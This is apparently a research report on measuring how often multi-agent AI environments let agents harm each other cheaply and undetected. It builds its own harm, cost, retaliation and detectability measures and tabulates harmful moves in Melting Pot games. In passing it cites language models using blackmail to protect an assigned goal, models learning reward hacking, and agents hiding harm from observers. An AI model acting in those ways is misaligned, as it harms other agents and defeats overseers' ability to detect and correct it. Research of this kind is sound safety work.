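# How often multi-agent AI environments let agents harm each other cheaply and without punishment

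## What counts as a cheap, unpunishable harm, and why it is measured

A multi-agent environment is a simulated world, or a shared computer system, in which several AI agents act at once and affect one another's results. Researchers use these environments to train and test agents. Many include moves that damage another agent, and some of those moves cause very little loss to the agent that makes them.

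*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a plain example, a game called Externality Mushrooms. Five players walk around a map eating mushrooms. A red mushroom gives its eater 1 point. An orange one takes 0.1 points from its eater and destroys each red mushroom with probability 0.25. If there are eight red mushrooms, eating an orange one destroys two of them on average, so the eater loses 0.1 points and removes 2 points' worth of food. The eater also loses its own share of that food, about 0.4 points if all five players forage equally well. Each player sees only a small window around itself, so a player farther away can lose food without seeing who destroyed it.

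A harm opportunity is a moment when an agent can take an action that lowers another agent's expected return. The harm is cheap if, before anyone reacts, the actor loses little compared with the loss it causes. It is unpunishable if the actor can expect no loss from the others' reactions, because they cannot see the act, identify the actor or respond. The opportunity rate is how often an environment offers cheap, unpunishable harm, per step or per episode. The uptake rate is the share of those opportunities that agents take. The opportunity rate depends largely on the rules and the map, though the agents' movements also affect it, while the uptake rate depends on the agents.

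In this report, an agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, which is one complete run of the game. Many agents in later sections learned by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes an action more likely when higher returns follow it. Others are language-model agents, which Bau Lab (2026), a research group, describes as language models with persistent memory, access to tools and some freedom to act without a person approving each step.

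Most of the environments are also mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. All five mushroom eaters do better if the mushrooms keep growing back, but each has an incentive to eat the red ones. Mixed-motive games give agents more choice about whether to harm others than purely competitive games, where hurting the opponent is the task, or games with one shared reward, where an agent that hurts another also hurts itself. According to Agapiou and colleagues, a clear majority of Melting Pot's scenarios are mixed-motive.

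### The Prisoner's Delight

The smallest formal version of the problem has two players and two moves. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, use it under the name Prisoner's Delight. Each player starts with 1 point. A player who chooses "Social" does nothing further. A player who chooses "Spiteful" pays c to remove a benefit b from the other. The numbers b and c add up to 1, which gives these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

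| | Other plays Social | Other plays Spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Play Social | 1 | c |
| Play Spiteful | b | 0 |

Choosing Spiteful leaves a player exactly c worse off, whatever the other player does. If c is above zero, a self-interested player therefore never chooses it. Spiteful players also die out in the simplest model of evolution, where a large population mixes at random, because both types meet the same partners and Social players always earn c more. At c = 0 the two moves earn the same, so neither argument rules out the harmful one.

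Spite can survive even when it lowers the spiteful player's own payoff, provided spiteful players meet victims often enough. Suppose that with probability r a player meets someone of the other type, and otherwise meets someone at random. A Social player's chance of meeting a Spiteful partner is then higher than a Spiteful player's by r, and each such meeting lowers the player's payoff by b. The Spiteful player gains rb relative to the Social player and loses c by acting spitefully, so it does better when r is greater than c/b. The biologist W. D. Hamilton derived the same rule for negative relatedness, where two individuals are genetically less alike than a pair drawn at random from the population. With b = 0.9 and c = 0.1, r must exceed one ninth.

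Fulker and colleagues added a way for that pattern to arise without anyone imposing it. They simulated 50 agents for a million rounds. In each round, every agent picked a partner to visit, played the game, and became more likely to return to partners that had given it high payoffs. Occasionally an agent copied the strategy of someone with a higher average payoff per interaction. All the agents learned to visit Social players, so Spiteful players received few visits and spent most of their time with victims, while Social players had to host everyone. When b was large enough relative to c, the Spiteful players' average payoff rose above the others', and spite spread by imitation through the whole population.

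In a simplified version of the model, one Spiteful agent is expected to start spreading when 3b − c is greater than 2. Since b and c add up to 1, b must be above 0.75, which makes the harm, b, more than three times the actor's own loss, c. This is a reason to record the harm ratio (the total loss to others divided by the actor's own loss) and not just whether a harmful move exists.

The result depends on how agents copy one another. Spite died out when the agents compared total payoffs instead of averages, and it failed to take over when they forgot old partners very slowly. Changing networks also don't favour spite in general. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023), which uses a different rule for reproduction and replacement, found that spite evolves less easily on changing networks than on fixed ones. The Prisoner's Delight therefore shows that a self-defeating harm can spread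 under some learning rules, but not whether the rules used to train AI systems are among them.

### One act, four motives

"Spiteful" in that model is only the name of a move. The simulated agents have no feelings about their victims, and the same move could have quite different causes in a trained agent. In Coins, another Melting Pot game, for example, two players each have their own colour of coin. A player gets 1 point for collecting any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

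An agent may take the other's coins for gain. Against a partner that never retaliates, taking coins regardless of colour scores highest, and the partner's loss is a by-product. Language models can also cause harm for gain. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites evaluations in which a model used blackmail to protect a goal assigned in its instructions.

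An agent can also take its partner's coins to deter theft. After a single coin is stolen from it, one of the programmed partners in Coins collects coins of either colour for the next 100 steps, which makes respecting its coins the better policy. Other taking is accidental, since an agent that has not learned to tell the colours apart will take the other's coins about half the time.

The remaining motive is spite. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This covers a general wish to harm, hostility to a particular group, and vengefulness, which is a wish to hurt wrongdoers for its own sake. It excludes an agent that punishes only because punishment works. Under Hamilton's older definition, quoted in *How to study the evolution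 of parametrized games?* (2024), a spiteful individual harms itself in order to harm another more. An agent that enjoys another's loss and can cause it without harming itself is therefore spiteful under the first definition but not under Hamilton's.

The label a paper gives a harmful behaviour does not establish the motive behind it. Coins includes a harsher partner with what Agapiou and colleagues call a "spiteful state", in which it goes after the other player's coins first, at some loss to itself. But it enters that state only after a theft and later returns to cooperation, so the programmed behaviour works as a deterrent. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes the orange mushrooms as "a punishment mechanism", although the rules let anyone eat one at any time, provoked or not.

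An agent's behaviour across varied circumstances is a better guide. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for research at the Center on Long-Term Risk (an organisation concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems), Taylor attributes a preference to a system if it chooses actions that it believes will bring about the same consequence across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. Taylor also wants measurements to distinguish disproportionate punishment from useful deterrence.

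Measuring cheap, unpunishable harm can help explain why an agent harms others. If the act earns nothing and nobody can see it, neither gain nor deterrence explains it, which leaves spite, accident, or a habit learned where the act was rewarded. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* reports using this logic with people, who had repeated chances to harm anonymous others without giving anything up and without the victims knowing. Harm is harder to interpret when the agent sacrifices something to cause it. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), some language models gave up their own gain to reduce a peer's advantage, which might reflect spite or a belief that the aim was to finish ahead.

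### How training could select for spite

The concern is that training might give an AI system a preference for harm that nobody intended. Macé and colleagues think this would matter most in conflicts between powerful systems. An agent that values the other side's loss has less reason to settle, because a fight that destroys resources on both sides seems less bad to it and winning seems better. They focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so preferences are likely to outlast other features of an agent's behaviour. They propose four ways training could produce a spiteful agent.

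The most strategic route is spite as a commitment device. If others believe that an agent will accept large losses to hurt them, they may give in to its demands, and training then rewards whatever made the threat believable. Games like Chicken, where one side's boldness reduces what the other gains from being bold, can favour such agents. But in the evolutionary models that Macé and colleagues draw on, selection does not favour spiteful preferences when nobody can observe them, so secret harm contributes little to this route.

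Spite can also be rewarded directly. When developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can improve its chance of being kept by lowering the others' scores, whether or not anyone notices who did it. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* uses a formula from a model by Morgan and Steglitz that scores a player by its own payoff minus β times the other's, where β runs from 0 to 1 and measures the "degree of spite". In the Prisoner's Delight, a Spiteful player gives up c to make the other lose b, which adds βb to its own score, so harming is the better move whenever b/c is greater than 1/β. Harming is never worthwhile at β = 0, but at β = 1, where only the difference between the players' payoffs counts, it is worthwhile whenever the other's loss is larger than the player's own.

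Imitation is a third route to spite. People often retaliate when it does them no good, and a system trained to copy human demonstrations may learn a spiteful aim because that aim predicts the demonstrations well. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about human data, and also note that people commonly make the mistake of treating negotiations as zero-sum. They point out that cooperation often depends on willingness to punish defectors, but they object to vengefulness as a crude tool for this.

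Finally, a tendency may generalise badly. Macé and colleagues suggest that human vengeance began as deterrence and then spread to cases where it deters nobody. A small pressure toward harm in training could grow similarly when the system faces unfamiliar situations.

How much of this applies to current systems depends on how developers train them. One commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* objected that the comparison with human evolution holds only if training includes a phase of competition among agents, which language-model training did not at the time. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) later found that standard reinforcement learning in multi-agent games made language-model agents opportunistic, even though the models started out inclined to cooperate. Opportunistic agents harm others for gain rather than out of spite, but the objection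 is weaker now that this kind of training exists.

### Why count the opportunities

Macé and colleagues say that information about "how conducive to spite AI training might be by default" is one of the things that would change their view of the problem. They mention selection on relative performance and environments that theoretically select for spite. The opportunity rate is part of that information.

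Suppose an agent has picked up some tendency to harm others. Let q be the number of opportunities for harm in an episode, u the share the agent takes, c the reward it gives up each time, and p the reward it expects to lose each time from others' reactions. The tendency then lowers its return by q × u × (c + p) per episode, and reinforcement learning works against the tendency only through that loss. If c is close to zero and p is zero, the loss is close to zero even when q and u are large, so training on the agent's own return will not correct it. The other agents do not deter it either, because they cannot lower its return in response.

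Macé and colleagues give a related example in which every agent threatens to retaliate forever after one defection, so nobody defects. The threat is never carried out, so training doesn't select against it, even if it is far too harsh. Harm that brings an agent no penalty also goes uncorrected, even though the agent does carry it out.

It does not follow that free harm breeds spite. An action that leaves the actor's return unchanged gets no encouragement either, and under scoring by own return alone a high opportunity rate merely leaves room for a tendency that came from somewhere else. Once developers score agents against one another, every free harm brings a gain of β times the victim's loss, and the opportunity rate multiplies it. An environment's opportunity rate therefore has to be read together with its scoring. (Remedies, such as changing the scoring or making harm visible, come later.)

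The number of chances to do harm also determines how much a test can reveal. If an agent had three chances to harm another and took none, the rate at which it takes such chances could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence and assuming the chances are independent. If it passed up 3,000 chances, that upper limit falls to about 0.1 percent. A report that agents behaved peacefully therefore means little unless it includes how many chances they had to harm each other.

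A more basic doubt, which Macé and colleagues take seriously, is that the actions available during training may not shape an agent's motives at all. If early training strongly shapes what comes later, developers would need to predict which rough aims a system picks up first and how these become lasting goals, and neither may be possible. Neural networks might never learn aims that refer to other agents' preferences, even after long training in mixed-motive games. If early training matters little, the outcome depends more on the scoring rule and on which solutions networks find most naturally, and a system could still only pretend to share the goal it was trained on.

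Evidence is mixed on whether models that learn to cheat become more broadly misaligned. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two language models on coding tasks that could be passed by cheating. Both learned to cheat and kept cheating on tasks with a different structure, but neither became egregiously misaligned. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, however, describes work in which models trained on examples of cheating did generalise toward malicious behaviour. The results may differ because the first models learned by trial and error and the second from examples. Neither experiment was about harming other agents, so they bear on cheap, unpunishable harm only by analogy.

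Taylor describes more direct tests, which train a model to act spitefully in simple games and then check whether it does so elsewhere. These would show whether spiteful behavior spreads once a model has learned it, but not whether ordinary competition leads models to learn it in the first place. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also studied the question about competition, using reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, but it had not published the results as of its 2025 review.

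## Scoring one opportunity: harm, cost, detection and retaliation

To count harm opportunities, a researcher has to work out how much each available action would hurt the other agents, what the actor would lose by taking it, and whether anyone could detect it and retaliate. Several published measures cover some of these factors, but none appears to cover all three. The formulas below are this report's own, though they borrow from those measures.

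### Measures that come close

The closest measure is the griefing factor, which blockchain designers use to judge how cheaply one participant can sabotage the rest. (A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, usually in return for payment.) *Discouragement Attacks* gives a system a griefing factor of N if an attacker can sacrifice $1 to make the other participants lose $N. The factor is infinite if the attacker can harm them for free or at a profit. In an example from *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, Alice can give up $1 to stop Bob from receiving $2, so her griefing factor is 2.

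The calculation needs a baseline, which *PREStO* (2019) sets by having every participant follow a default strategy from a given starting state. One participant then switches strategies, and the factor is the victim's loss divided by the switcher's. Adding up all the victims' losses before dividing gives a factor for the whole network. This is effectively the harm ratio, but it leaves out whether the victims can tell who hurt them and how they respond.

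The ratio of the others' loss to the agent's own can also be very large when the harm is small. *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies* (2021) found that griefing is a prevalent threat at the Nash equilibria of a mining model, the points where no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Simple calculus offers a possible explanation. Suppose an agent has chosen the amount of computing power that is best for itself. If it changes that amount by a small δ, it loses about kδ²/2, while the others lose roughly mδ. The ratio is then 2m/(kδ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks. A well-trained agent with a continuous choice may therefore nearly always be able to do a tiny harm at a far smaller loss to itself. A useful count needs a minimum size of harm as well as a minimum ratio.

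A different kind of measure describes a whole game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates how much agents must share their rewards before selfish play stops hurting the group. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, so agent i receives

s × (its own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

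The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. It lies between 1/n, where everyone effectively has the same reward, and 1, where no sharing is needed.

Most simulated worlds are too complicated to calculate the level directly, so the researchers estimated it by training agents. They began with one agent, added others one at a time until selfish habits could form, and then lowered s in stages of 18 million environment steps each. Their estimate is the largest s at which total reward was not statistically worse than the best they saw. It was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest, where overpicking kills apple patches, and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. In these seven-player games, an agent has to value a point for another player at about 0.4 of its own point in Commons Harvest and half in Clean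 Up. The ranges are approximate because each setting had only five training runs.

Externality Mushrooms was not a social dilemma by the researchers' definition. Total reward was highest with one selfish player among the five, and agents generally did better by eating green mushrooms, which share 2 points among everyone. Eating a green mushroom helps more green ones grow, and the other players then eat those. But the game also has orange mushrooms, so a game with little conflict between individual and group can still let agents harm each other while giving up little reward. The Prisoner's Delight is the extreme case, because no reward sharing is needed as long as playing Spiteful lowers the player's own reward at all, however large the harm ratio. The self-interest level therefore can't be used to measure the opportunity rate.

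Agapiou and colleagues suggest a simpler check for Melting Pot, which is to see whether the average return of the background population (the fixed agents) falls when the tested agents join it. This would show the harm the tested agents did, but not the opportunities for harm they passed up or what they gave up to cause it.

### Harm, own cost and retaliation loss

Suppose agent i is choosing an action in some state. An action is harmless if every other agent's expected return is at least what it would be if i stood still. The reference action, a₀, is the harmless action with the highest expected return for i. For any other action a, let V_j(a) be agent j's expected return if i takes a and the others carry on as they would have after a₀. Let W_i(a) be i's expected return if i takes a and the others may react.

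| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Harm, H | The sum of V_j(a₀) − V_j(a) over every other agent j that loses |
| Own cost, c | V_i(a₀) − V_i(a) |
| Retaliation loss, p | V_i(a) − W_i(a) |
| Harm ratio | H / c |

The actor's full loss is c + p, the same sum that determines how strongly reinforcement learning works against a harmful tendency.

H counts only the agents that lose, because otherwise an act that took 2 points from one agent and gave them to another would look harmless. But an action that is equally likely to make a victim lose 10 points or gain 10 still has an H of zero. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which also measures harm against a default action, gives a similar example of two medical treatments with the same average effect. One harms nobody, while the other gives a bad outcome to 10 percent of patients who would have done well without it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement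 Learning* (2026) separates the harm rate, the proportion of individuals an action leaves worse off, from the harm value, the expected size of their loss. Where such gambles matter, researchers should report the harm rate as well as H.

The split between c and p depends on what "carry on" means. If the simulator replays the other agents' recorded moves exactly, a player will walk to a mushroom that no longer exists and try to eat it, which exaggerates the harm. If the players are free to look for other food, they may also retaliate against the culprit. One compromise is to let them forage normally but remove anything from their observations that shows who did it. Even then, a player that attacks everyone when food disappears will distort c.

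Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, isolated the part of an action's effect that runs through other agents. They keep the original action but make the chosen agents respond as if an alternative action had been taken. In their simulated hospital, an AI proposes treatments for sepsis and a clinician may override them. The researchers examined alternative AI treatments that would have raised the patient's chance of a good outcome by more than 80 percentage points. At one fairly high level of trust in the AI, close to 40 percent of these had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician's behaviour alone. It would therefore be a serious mistake to attribute the whole effect to the AI's own action.

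Their measure differs slightly from p, which also includes the others' reactions after the harm has actually happened. They note that researchers could use it to define the harm an action does through other agents, but leave that for later work.

### The orange mushroom, worked through

Suppose an Externality Mushrooms map has 16 red mushrooms, which five players would share equally. If one player stands still for a moment, each player can still expect 3.2 points. If that player eats an orange mushroom instead, it destroys four red ones on average. The player loses 0.1 points for eating it and 0.8 points from its share of the destroyed mushrooms, so its cost c is 0.9. The other four players lose 0.8 points each, so the total harm H is 3.2 and the harm ratio H/c is about 3.6.

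The answer depends on the reference action:

| Instead of eating the orange mushroom, the player could have... | Own cost | Harm to others | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood still | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Eaten a green mushroom | 1.3 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Eaten a red mushroom | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

If a green mushroom is within reach, eating it is the reference action under the formulas, because it gives the eater 0.4 points and harms nobody. H then includes the 1.6 points that the player failed to give the others. A researcher who doesn't count withheld help as harm could measure H from standing still, which lowers the ratio to about 2.5. Strictly, eating a red mushroom can't be the reference action, since it takes food that others would have eaten. That rule excludes ordinary foraging, so some researchers may prefer to define normal play and use it as the reference. *An analysis of griefs and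 griefing factors* does this by comparing every attack with honest participation.

The ratio also depends on the number of red mushrooms. If five players share R of them equally, the ratio is 4R/(R + 2), which is 1.3 with one red mushroom, 3.2 with eight, and approaches 4 as R grows. The eater's position can matter even more. With 16 red mushrooms, a player too far away to reach any of them gives up only 0.1 points while the others lose 4 in total, for a ratio of 40. A player that would have eaten half of them loses slightly more than the others do combined.

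This simple version leaves out regrowth. Whenever a player eats a mushroom of any colour, a red one regrows with probability 0.25. If each meal brings back at most one red mushroom and players eat them all, every red mushroom is eventually worth 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ..., or about 1.33 points. After allowing for the chance that eating the orange mushroom itself brings back a red one, the expected loss of food rises from 4 points to 5. The eater's cost becomes 1.1 and the others' loss 4, so the harm grows by a quarter but the ratio of harm to cost is still about 3.6. Spoilage could make the loss smaller, because uneaten red mushrooms spoil after 75 steps and players might never have eaten some of those destroyed. Orange mushrooms always grow back, so the opportunity doesn't run out.

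It also leaves out digestion. Players digest red mushrooms instantly, while green ones freeze the eater for 5 steps and blue ones for 10. Agapiou and colleagues give no digestion time for orange mushrooms. If there is one, the foraging time lost to it belongs in c.

The calculation also leaves out other players' reactions. Suppose another player responds by eating an orange mushroom with probability r. This destroys, on average, three of the 12 remaining red mushrooms, and the first eater loses 0.6 points, so p is 0.6r. The method of Triantafyllou and colleagues would give 0.8r, because it applies the same reaction to a map that still has all 16 red mushrooms. The responding player doesn't need to know who caused the first harm, but it loses 0.7 points itself and hurts three players who may be innocent.

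That example shows that unpunished harm is not always unpunishable. If the other players never retaliate, p is zero even if they could have. To test whether harm is unpunishable, researchers should also calculate p with co-players that retaliate as effectively as their observations and actions allow. Against such co-players, eating the orange mushroom is not perfectly safe, but the eater's loss from one avenger's retaliation is less than a fifth of the harm it causes.

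*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds several Melting Pot games to run faster and changes this rule. Its orange mushroom takes 0.2 points from every agent, including the eater, and destroys nothing. With five players, the eater loses 0.2 (c) and the other four lose 0.8 in total (H), so the ratio H/c is exactly 4, regardless of how much food is left or where the eater stands. *SocialJax* also changes the digestion times to 10 steps for red, 15 for green and 20 for blue. Results about harm in one version of the game may therefore not hold in the other.

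### Who could name the culprit

Detectability measures how well an observer can identify the agent responsible from what it actually saw. Let A be the share of cases in which the observer names the right agent, and A₀ the share it would get right by making the best guess without that evidence. Then

D = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

D is 0 if the evidence doesn't help the observer and 1 if the observer is always right. Researchers should calculate it separately for the victim, the other agents, the environment's referee (the program that applies the rules) and human overseers, since each sees different things and can respond differently.

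In Externality Mushrooms, a victim has four suspects, so A₀ is 25 percent if all are equally likely. If the victim's small observation window shows that one suspect was too far from any orange mushroom to have eaten one, the victim can guess among the other three, but D is still only 0.11. A referee with access to the full state can always identify the eater, but it won't punish the eater unless a rule uses that information. Human overseers could identify the eater from a recording. If they watch a random 5 percent of episodes and are always right about those, their D across all episodes is 0.05.

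A protocol can't always tell which participant caused a harm. On the Ethereum blockchain, computers called validators vote on recent blocks of transactions, and another validator collects the votes into the next block. If a vote is missing, the protocol can't distinguish a voter who sent it late from a block producer who left it out, so it can't penalise the guilty party more heavily. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* points out that at least one of the two must therefore have a griefing factor of 1 or more against the other. If the voter loses x and the producer loses y, whoever is at fault, the voter's griefing factor against the producer is y/x and the producer's against the voter is x/y.

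Research on why teams of language-model agents fail gives a rough idea of how well observers can identify the responsible agent from a written record. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures and asked models to name the agent responsible. GPT-4o, given the full log but not the correct answer to the task, was right 51 percent of the time for automatically generated teams and 53 percent for a hand-built one. Random guessing would score 29 and 12 percent respectively, so D is about 0.31 and 0.47. Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because an observer could beat it on the hand-built team by always blaming the web browser, the agent that caused the most failures.

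Observers have improved since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.3 percent on the same failures by having a model trace how each step used information from earlier ones. The same model scored 62.5 percent when it judged the whole log at once. Detectability therefore depends on who is observing and when, as well as on the environment, and overseers may now be able to trace harm that they could not trace in 2025.

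Detection is easier to score when researchers know the right answer for certain. The three experts who labelled the 184 failures spent about 84 hours on them and were initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes a later collection, Who&When Pro, whose creators took successful runs, inserted an error at a known point and kept only the runs that then failed. To test detectability, a researcher could similarly pick an agent at random, make it carry out the harmful act, and ask each observer who did it. The test should also include runs in which no agent did harm, so that "nobody" can be the right answer.

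These accuracy figures probably overstate how easily observers could catch a deliberate culprit. The agents had made mistakes and weren't trying to avoid blame, and the observers had the whole log, while a victim usually has much less information.

### From single acts to rates

A moment counts as a cheap, unpunishable harm opportunity if the agent has at least one action for which H is at least some minimum h, H is at least K times c, and p is no more than a small tolerance. Writing the cost condition as H ≥ Kc avoids dividing by zero when c is zero. If c is negative, the agent gains from the harm, and researchers should count these cases separately because harming another agent for gain is not evidence of spite.

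Both the opportunity rate and the uptake rate can change a lot with the thresholds. As an invented example, suppose an agent comes within reach of an orange mushroom ten times in an episode, when there are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 20 red mushrooms on the map. It eats the orange one when there are 2 and when there are 8. Leaving retaliation and the minimum harm aside, the counts are:

| Minimum harm ratio, K | Opportunities | Taken | Uptake rate |
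|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

All ten moments would qualify at each of these values of K under the rule that Guo and colleagues use. But none would qualify if the minimum harm were 1 point, because their orange mushroom takes only 0.8 points in total from the others. The original game would still have seven opportunities at K = 3. Either version can look more dangerous depending on the thresholds chosen, so a single count is of little use unless its thresholds are explained.

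It is better to report the counts over a range of K. To help interpret them, *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* gives each player a threshold, which is the lowest griefing factor at which that player is willing to do harm. Opportunities at K = 2 would tempt an agent with a threshold of 2 or less, but an agent with a threshold of 10 would ignore nearly all of them.

The number of opportunities also depends on the unit of counting. An agent that stands beside one orange mushroom for 20 steps has 20 opportunities if each step counts, but arguably makes only one decision. Treating the steps as 20 independent refusals would make the agent look more peaceful than the evidence supports. Researchers can group consecutive steps into one encounter, or at least calculate uncertainty by episode. They also need to say how far ahead they look, because an orange mushroom five steps away is an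 opportunity only if the count includes short plans, in which case c includes the walking time.

Uptake also needs a baseline, since even an agent that moves at random will sometimes eat an orange mushroom. Existing tests may not record these acts. Guo and colleagues, for example, measure cooperation in the mushroom game by counting the blue mushrooms agents eat, which benefit only others, so an agent could score well while also eating orange ones.

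### Estimating the numbers by simulation

In most environments nobody can calculate V and W exactly, so researchers usually estimate them with rollouts: they save the state, run many copies of the game from that point with different actions, and average the results. SocialJax is well suited to this because its step function takes the current state as an input and it runs quickly. With 20 agents acting at random, it runs about 950,000 steps of the mushroom game per second across 4,096 parallel copies. Testing eight actions at each of 5,000 decisions, with 100 rollouts of 200 steps per action, once with reactions and once without, would take 1.6 billion steps, or about half an hour at that speed. Trained agents would be slower because a neural network has to choose every move, and language-model agents would be slower still.

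A hundred rollouts may not be enough. The number of red mushrooms that one orange mushroom destroys varies randomly, and with 16 on the map this gives the others' loss a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The average of 100 rollouts would have a standard error of about 0.14, and reducing that to 0.05 would take nearly 800. Differences in how players forage add more noise. Starting each pair of rollouts from the same random seed removes some of the noise until the two games diverge.

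Small costs matter most here and are the hardest to estimate. If the true c is 0.05 but the estimate could be off by 0.1, a researcher can't tell whether harming another agent has a small cost, no cost or a benefit, and the estimated ratio H/c may be very large or negative. Estimating H − Kc and checking whether it is clearly above zero is more reliable because it avoids dividing by c.

If the researcher chooses the reference action because it had the highest average in a set of noisy rollouts, that average is probably too high, and c will be too. Re-estimating the average from fresh rollouts fixes this. Searching many decisions for opportunities also produces false alarms. If none of the 5,000 decisions offered a real opportunity, a test with a 5 percent false positive rate would still flag about 250.

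Sometimes the researcher has only a model of the environment and a log of what happened, and must infer the random events that led to the logged outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this in a game where they knew the true answers. Their estimates stayed fairly accurate when the probabilities they assumed for agents acting randomly were off by up to 0.05. A wrong assumption about how chance affects the agents' choices could cause much larger errors.

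Running more rollouts won't correct for a poor choice of co-players. Agents that have finished training may not react to a harm they have never encountered, so p will be close to zero, while agents that are still learning might start to avoid or attack the culprit after a few episodes. Victims may also leave altogether. *Discouragement Attacks* proposes a change to validators' pay that limits the griefing factor, but its derivation of that limit doesn't account for victims who withdraw.

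## Finding the opportunities in Melting Pot's rules

Melting Pot is a collection of small game worlds that researchers at DeepMind built to test how AI agents cope with partners they have never met. Each world, called a substrate, is a map with its objects, rules and rewards but no players. A scenario adds focal agents, which a researcher has trained on that substrate, and a background population of bots that the focal agents have never encountered. Agapiou and colleagues report over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and they describe the rules of 49 substrates individually. The counts below cover those 49.

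The test score is the average return of the focal agents. Focal agents are the minority in visitor scenarios and the majority in resident scenarios, with bots making up the rest of the group. In both, the bots' losses affect the score only through how the bots respond.

### What players can see

A player usually sees an 11-by-11 window of squares, covering nine rows ahead of it, its own row, one row behind, and five columns to each side. Because the window extends mostly forward, two players can be close together while only one sees the other. In *Clean Up*, a page from meltingpot-pz, a separate rebuild of the Melting Pot games, the zapping beam has a reach of three squares, so a player can fire from two or three squares directly behind its target while outside the target's view.

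Bystanders may still see the shot. The Clean Up map in that rebuild is 21 by 30 squares, so one player's window covers at most 19 percent of it. If the five other players stood and faced at random, the chance that at least one of them could see a given shot would be up to 65 percent. In Allelopathic Harvest, the map is larger and a window covers at most 14 percent of it, but there are 14 bystanders, so the chance rises to as much as about 87 percent. These figures are rough because players actually gather around food, but they suggest that a small window hides an act from a particular victim much better than from a crowd.

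Some acts also leave a trace that identifies the actor later. In Territory, players earn points by painting walls, each in its own colour, so a stolen wall shows who stole it. A wall destroyed with the zapping beam leaves only a gap, with no sign of who destroyed it. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player that plants berries takes on their colour. A zap marks the victim instead, so a passer-by can tell that the player was hit but not who hit it.

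In the rebuild's version of Clean Up, each player observes how many others cleaned the river on the current step. A player can therefore tell that somebody is leaving the work to others, but not who.

### The harmful moves

The table lists harmful actions in 15 substrates. Most of the rules come from Agapiou and colleagues. The time a zapped player spends out in Commons Harvest comes from meltingpot-pz's *Commons Harvest*, and the stamina an action uses in Predator-Prey comes from meltingpot-pz's *Predator Prey*. "Out" means the player is off the map and can't earn anything.

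| Substrate | Harmful action | Cost to the actor | Loss to the victim | Who can see it | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | Zap a player twice within 50 steps | Two actions | Up to 25 steps frozen, then 25 steps out and a 10-point fine | Players facing that way | Zap back later |
| Boat Race | Flail while the partner paddles | A slower crossing | 0.5 points at a time, and the same slow crossing | The partner | Flail too, or change partner for the next race |
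| Chemistry: Three Metabolic Cycles | Overuse the food cycle that needs the most energy | None at first, because it pays more | Less energy for everyone's food | Players nearby | None listed |
| Chicken: Arena | Collect "hawk" pieces and challenge a player that has collected nothing | None | About 2.1 points | Nobody can see what another player holds | Play hawk next time |
| Clean Up | Zap a player | One action | 50 steps out | Players facing that way | Zap back later |
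| Coins | Take a coin of the partner's colour | None; it pays 1 point | 2 points | The partner has only one suspect | Take coins in return |
| Collaborative Cooking: Crowded | Stand in the only gap between the two halves of the kitchen | Its own cooking time | Everyone else's way through | Players nearby | Pass food over the counter |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Zap a player | One action | 4 steps out | Players facing that way | Zap back |
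| Commons Harvest: Open | Eat the last apple in a patch | None at first; it pays 1 point | All the apples the patch would have grown | Players nearby | Zap the eater, if anyone saw it |
| Coop Mining | Join two players who are mining gold | One action | The attempt fails, and it was worth 8 points to each miner | The miners | Spoil the culprit's gold in return |
| Daycare | As the child, go 200 steps without eating | Its own meals, then 100 steps out | The parent earns nothing for 100 steps | The parent sees the child's hunger level | None listed |
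| Externality Mushrooms | Eat an orange mushroom | 0.1 points and a share of the lost food | Food for all the others | Players nearby | Eat another orange one |
| Factory of the Commons | Put a shared cube into the wasteful machine | None at first; it pays an extra apple | One cube fewer for the rest of the game | Players nearby | Shove or grapple the culprit |
| Hidden Agenda | As the impostor, freeze a crewmate | The risk of a vote | Frozen for the rest of the game | Any witness sets off a vote | Vote the impostor out |
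| Predator-Prey | As a predator, eat another predator | Some stamina | 200 steps out | The victim, since the attacker is on the next square | Eat the attacker later |
| Territory: Rooms | Zap a player twice | Two actions | Out for good, and all its walls | Players facing that way | None from the victim |

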